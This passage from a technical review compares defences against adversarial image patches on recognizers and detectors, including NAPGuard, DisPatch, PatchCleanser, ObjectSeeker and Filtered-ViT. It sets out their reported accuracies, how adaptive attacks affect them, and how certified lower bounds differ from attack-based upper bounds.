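The other two kinds of patch, both designed for clothing, were not in the training data. Retraining raised scores on these by an average of 29 points, three times the gain on the other five, mainly because the original defences had done so badly on them. The final scores were still lower than on the familiar kinds. Retrained NAPGuard reached 71 to 73% on the new kinds and 85 to 86% on the familiar ones, while Adyolo reached 22% and 38% on the new ones. Neither new kind is natural-looking, so the test doesn't show how well the retrained defences would handle patches from an unfamiliar image generator.

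### Patches made with the defence in mind

Zheng and colleagues made the patches in their main comparison with white-box access to undefended detectors, so those patches did not take the defences into account. Their adaptive attacks, which did, substantially reduced the protection of several defences. SAC was easily bypassed and LGS was also vulnerable, while PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, which had led the main comparison.

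The reasons Zheng and colleagues give for these differences deserve different amounts of trust. They say Zmask and Jedi held up relatively well because both check for properties that a patch apparently needs in order to work, so a patch without those properties is also weaker. If this is correct, it is a real advantage. They attribute PAD's result to a complex model that makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model. These two reasons explain why this particular search failed, but they don't rule out an effective patch that a better search might find.

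In *Vax-a-Net*, the defended VGG-19's accuracy was 64.2% against patches made on the undefended network and 41.0% against patches made on the defended network. Gittings and colleagues tested the two competing defences only with patches made on the undefended network, so a fair comparison should use the 64.2% figure for *Vax-a-Net*. The competitors scored 23.2% and 12.0%, and could score even lower under adaptive attacks.

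### Replacing the patch instead of removing it

In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) replace suspicious areas with newly generated content instead of blacking them out. Their program, DisPatch, divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 × 32 cells. A diffusion model fills in the white cells using the black ones as context, then does the reverse. Together, the two results form a completely regenerated image.

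The program then measures how much each pixel changed and sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed little and those that changed a lot. It keeps the original pixels in the first group and replaces those in the second with the regenerated ones. This method requires no examples of patches, but it always forms two groups, so it replaces part of the image even when there is no patch.

Ma and colleagues tested three kinds of patch for hiding people on three detectors. Average precision under attack was 68.6% without a defence, 87.2% with PAD and 89.3% with DisPatch. PAD found slightly more of the people, with an average recall of 68.1% compared with 66.7% for DisPatch. DisPatch took about a third of a second per image, far less than PAD. On clean images, DisPatch raised average precision from 93.9% to 95.1%, perhaps because the diffusion model and the detectors were trained on the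 same photograph collection. A detector trained on other images might not benefit.

DisPatch also helped on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, where it lowered the rate at which detectors reported any false object from 42.4% to 24.8%. It was less effective against BigGAN patches on YOLOv3, where average precision reached 84.0%, versus 90.3% against unrestricted patches. A natural-looking patch may change less when a diffusion model redraws it, which would make it harder to find.

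The checkerboard may have another weakness. The program works at 512 × 512 pixels, so each cell is 16 pixels wide. A larger patch extends over several cells, so parts of it remain in the diffusion model's input while the model redraws the rest. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that patch-like patterns sometimes remain visible, but report that these patterns no longer mislead the detector. Their claim of strong robustness to adaptive attacks needs the same caution as DIFFender's result, because DisPatch relies on a random diffusion process.

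### Proving that no patch can work

A certified defence replaces the search for a harmful patch with a proof that none exists for a given image. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, does this by covering parts of the image with masks. The masks overlap so that, wherever the patch is, at least one of them hides it completely. The procedure has two rounds:

1. The program applies one mask at a time and records the recognizer's label. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
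2. If they disagree, the program examines each mask that gave a minority label. It keeps this mask in place and adds every other mask in turn. If the label never changes, the program outputs it. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

An image is certified if the recognizer labels it correctly under every possible pair of masks. This is enough because, if someone adds a patch, one of the masks hides it completely, and the label with that mask is correct. So if all labels agree in the first round, they are correct. If they disagree, a wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes when the program examines the mask that hides the patch.

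For a patch 32 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image, a grid of 6 × 6 masks is enough if each is 64 pixels wide. That gives 36 single masks and 630 pairs. Two masks can cover about 16% of the image, so certification fails if the recognizer can't identify the object with that much hidden.

The proof doesn't depend on the patch's pattern or how someone found it, so adaptive attacks can't defeat it within its limits. But it assumes a single patch small enough for one mask to cover. Xiang and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet for square patches covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

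ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, assumes one patch per image. When Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person, average precision on the two detectors they tested it with was about 50% with the defence and 70% without it. Even with a single patch, certified defences can do worse than other defences in ordinary tests. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, YOLOv3 scored 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. That comparison doesn't measure the advantage of a certificate, which is its guarantee.

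### Four patches in the corners

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) addresses images with several patches. Its defence builds on derandomized smoothing, which classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and counts each result as a vote. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 strips of width s, so a 32-pixel patch can affect 50 of the 224 possible 19-pixel strips. At worst, it moves all 50 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes.

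Filtered-ViT adds a median filter before the vote. For each pixel, the filter chooses the colour with the smallest total distance to the colours in a window around it, which removes isolated outliers. The windows are at most 7 pixels wide, while a square patch covering 1% of a 224 × 224 image is about 22 pixels wide, so a window in the middle of the patch contains only patch pixels. The filter can blur the pattern there but can't restore the photograph underneath.

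Khanal and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 79.8% and a robust accuracy of 46.3% against four patches, each covering 1% of the image. They made the patches with LaVAN, so the 46.3% measures resistance to particular attacks and is not a certified guarantee. The filter also makes robustness harder to prove because its weights can depend on an attention map. If the map takes in the whole image, a patch could influence the filter far beyond the patch's borders.

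The corners are also fairly easy to defend. Patches there usually leave the main object uncovered, and the top and bottom ones lie in the same columns. If the strips are vertical, 19 pixels wide and wrap around from one side of the image to the other, the four patches touch only 62 strips, compared with 160 for four patches in well-separated columns.

### Upper and lower bounds

Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the recognizer labels correctly whatever patch of the allowed size someone adds. An attack tries only some of these patches, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. When several attacks give different results, as with *Vax-a-Net*, the lowest accuracy is the closest bound. A certificate gives a lower bound, because images it doesn't cover may also be safe.

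Suppose a defended recognizer labels 840 of 1,000 images correctly without a patch. The certificate covers 620 of them for patches 32 pixels wide, and the strongest known attack with patches of that size leaves 740 correct. The worst-case accuracy is between 62% and 74%. For the 120 images that withstand the attack but aren't certified, nobody has found a harmful patch or proved that none exists. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof could raise the lower one. If an attack succeeds on a certified image, the proof, the program or the test conditions must contain a mistake.

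Both bounds have to refer to the same images, patch size and number of patches. If the attack uses 1% patches and the certificate covers 2% patches, part of the gap between the bounds could come from the difference in size.

Bounds can also show which of two systems is more robust when neither's worst-case accuracy is known exactly. Li and Ji's GDPA-trained recognizer is 56.9% accurate against LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image, so its worst-case accuracy can't be higher than that. PatchCleanser's worst-case accuracy is at least 62.1% for a single square patch of the same size. PatchCleanser is therefore more robust to such patches on ImageNet, even if attacks improve. Part of the difference may come from PatchCleanser's underlying recognizer, which was much more accurate on clean images.
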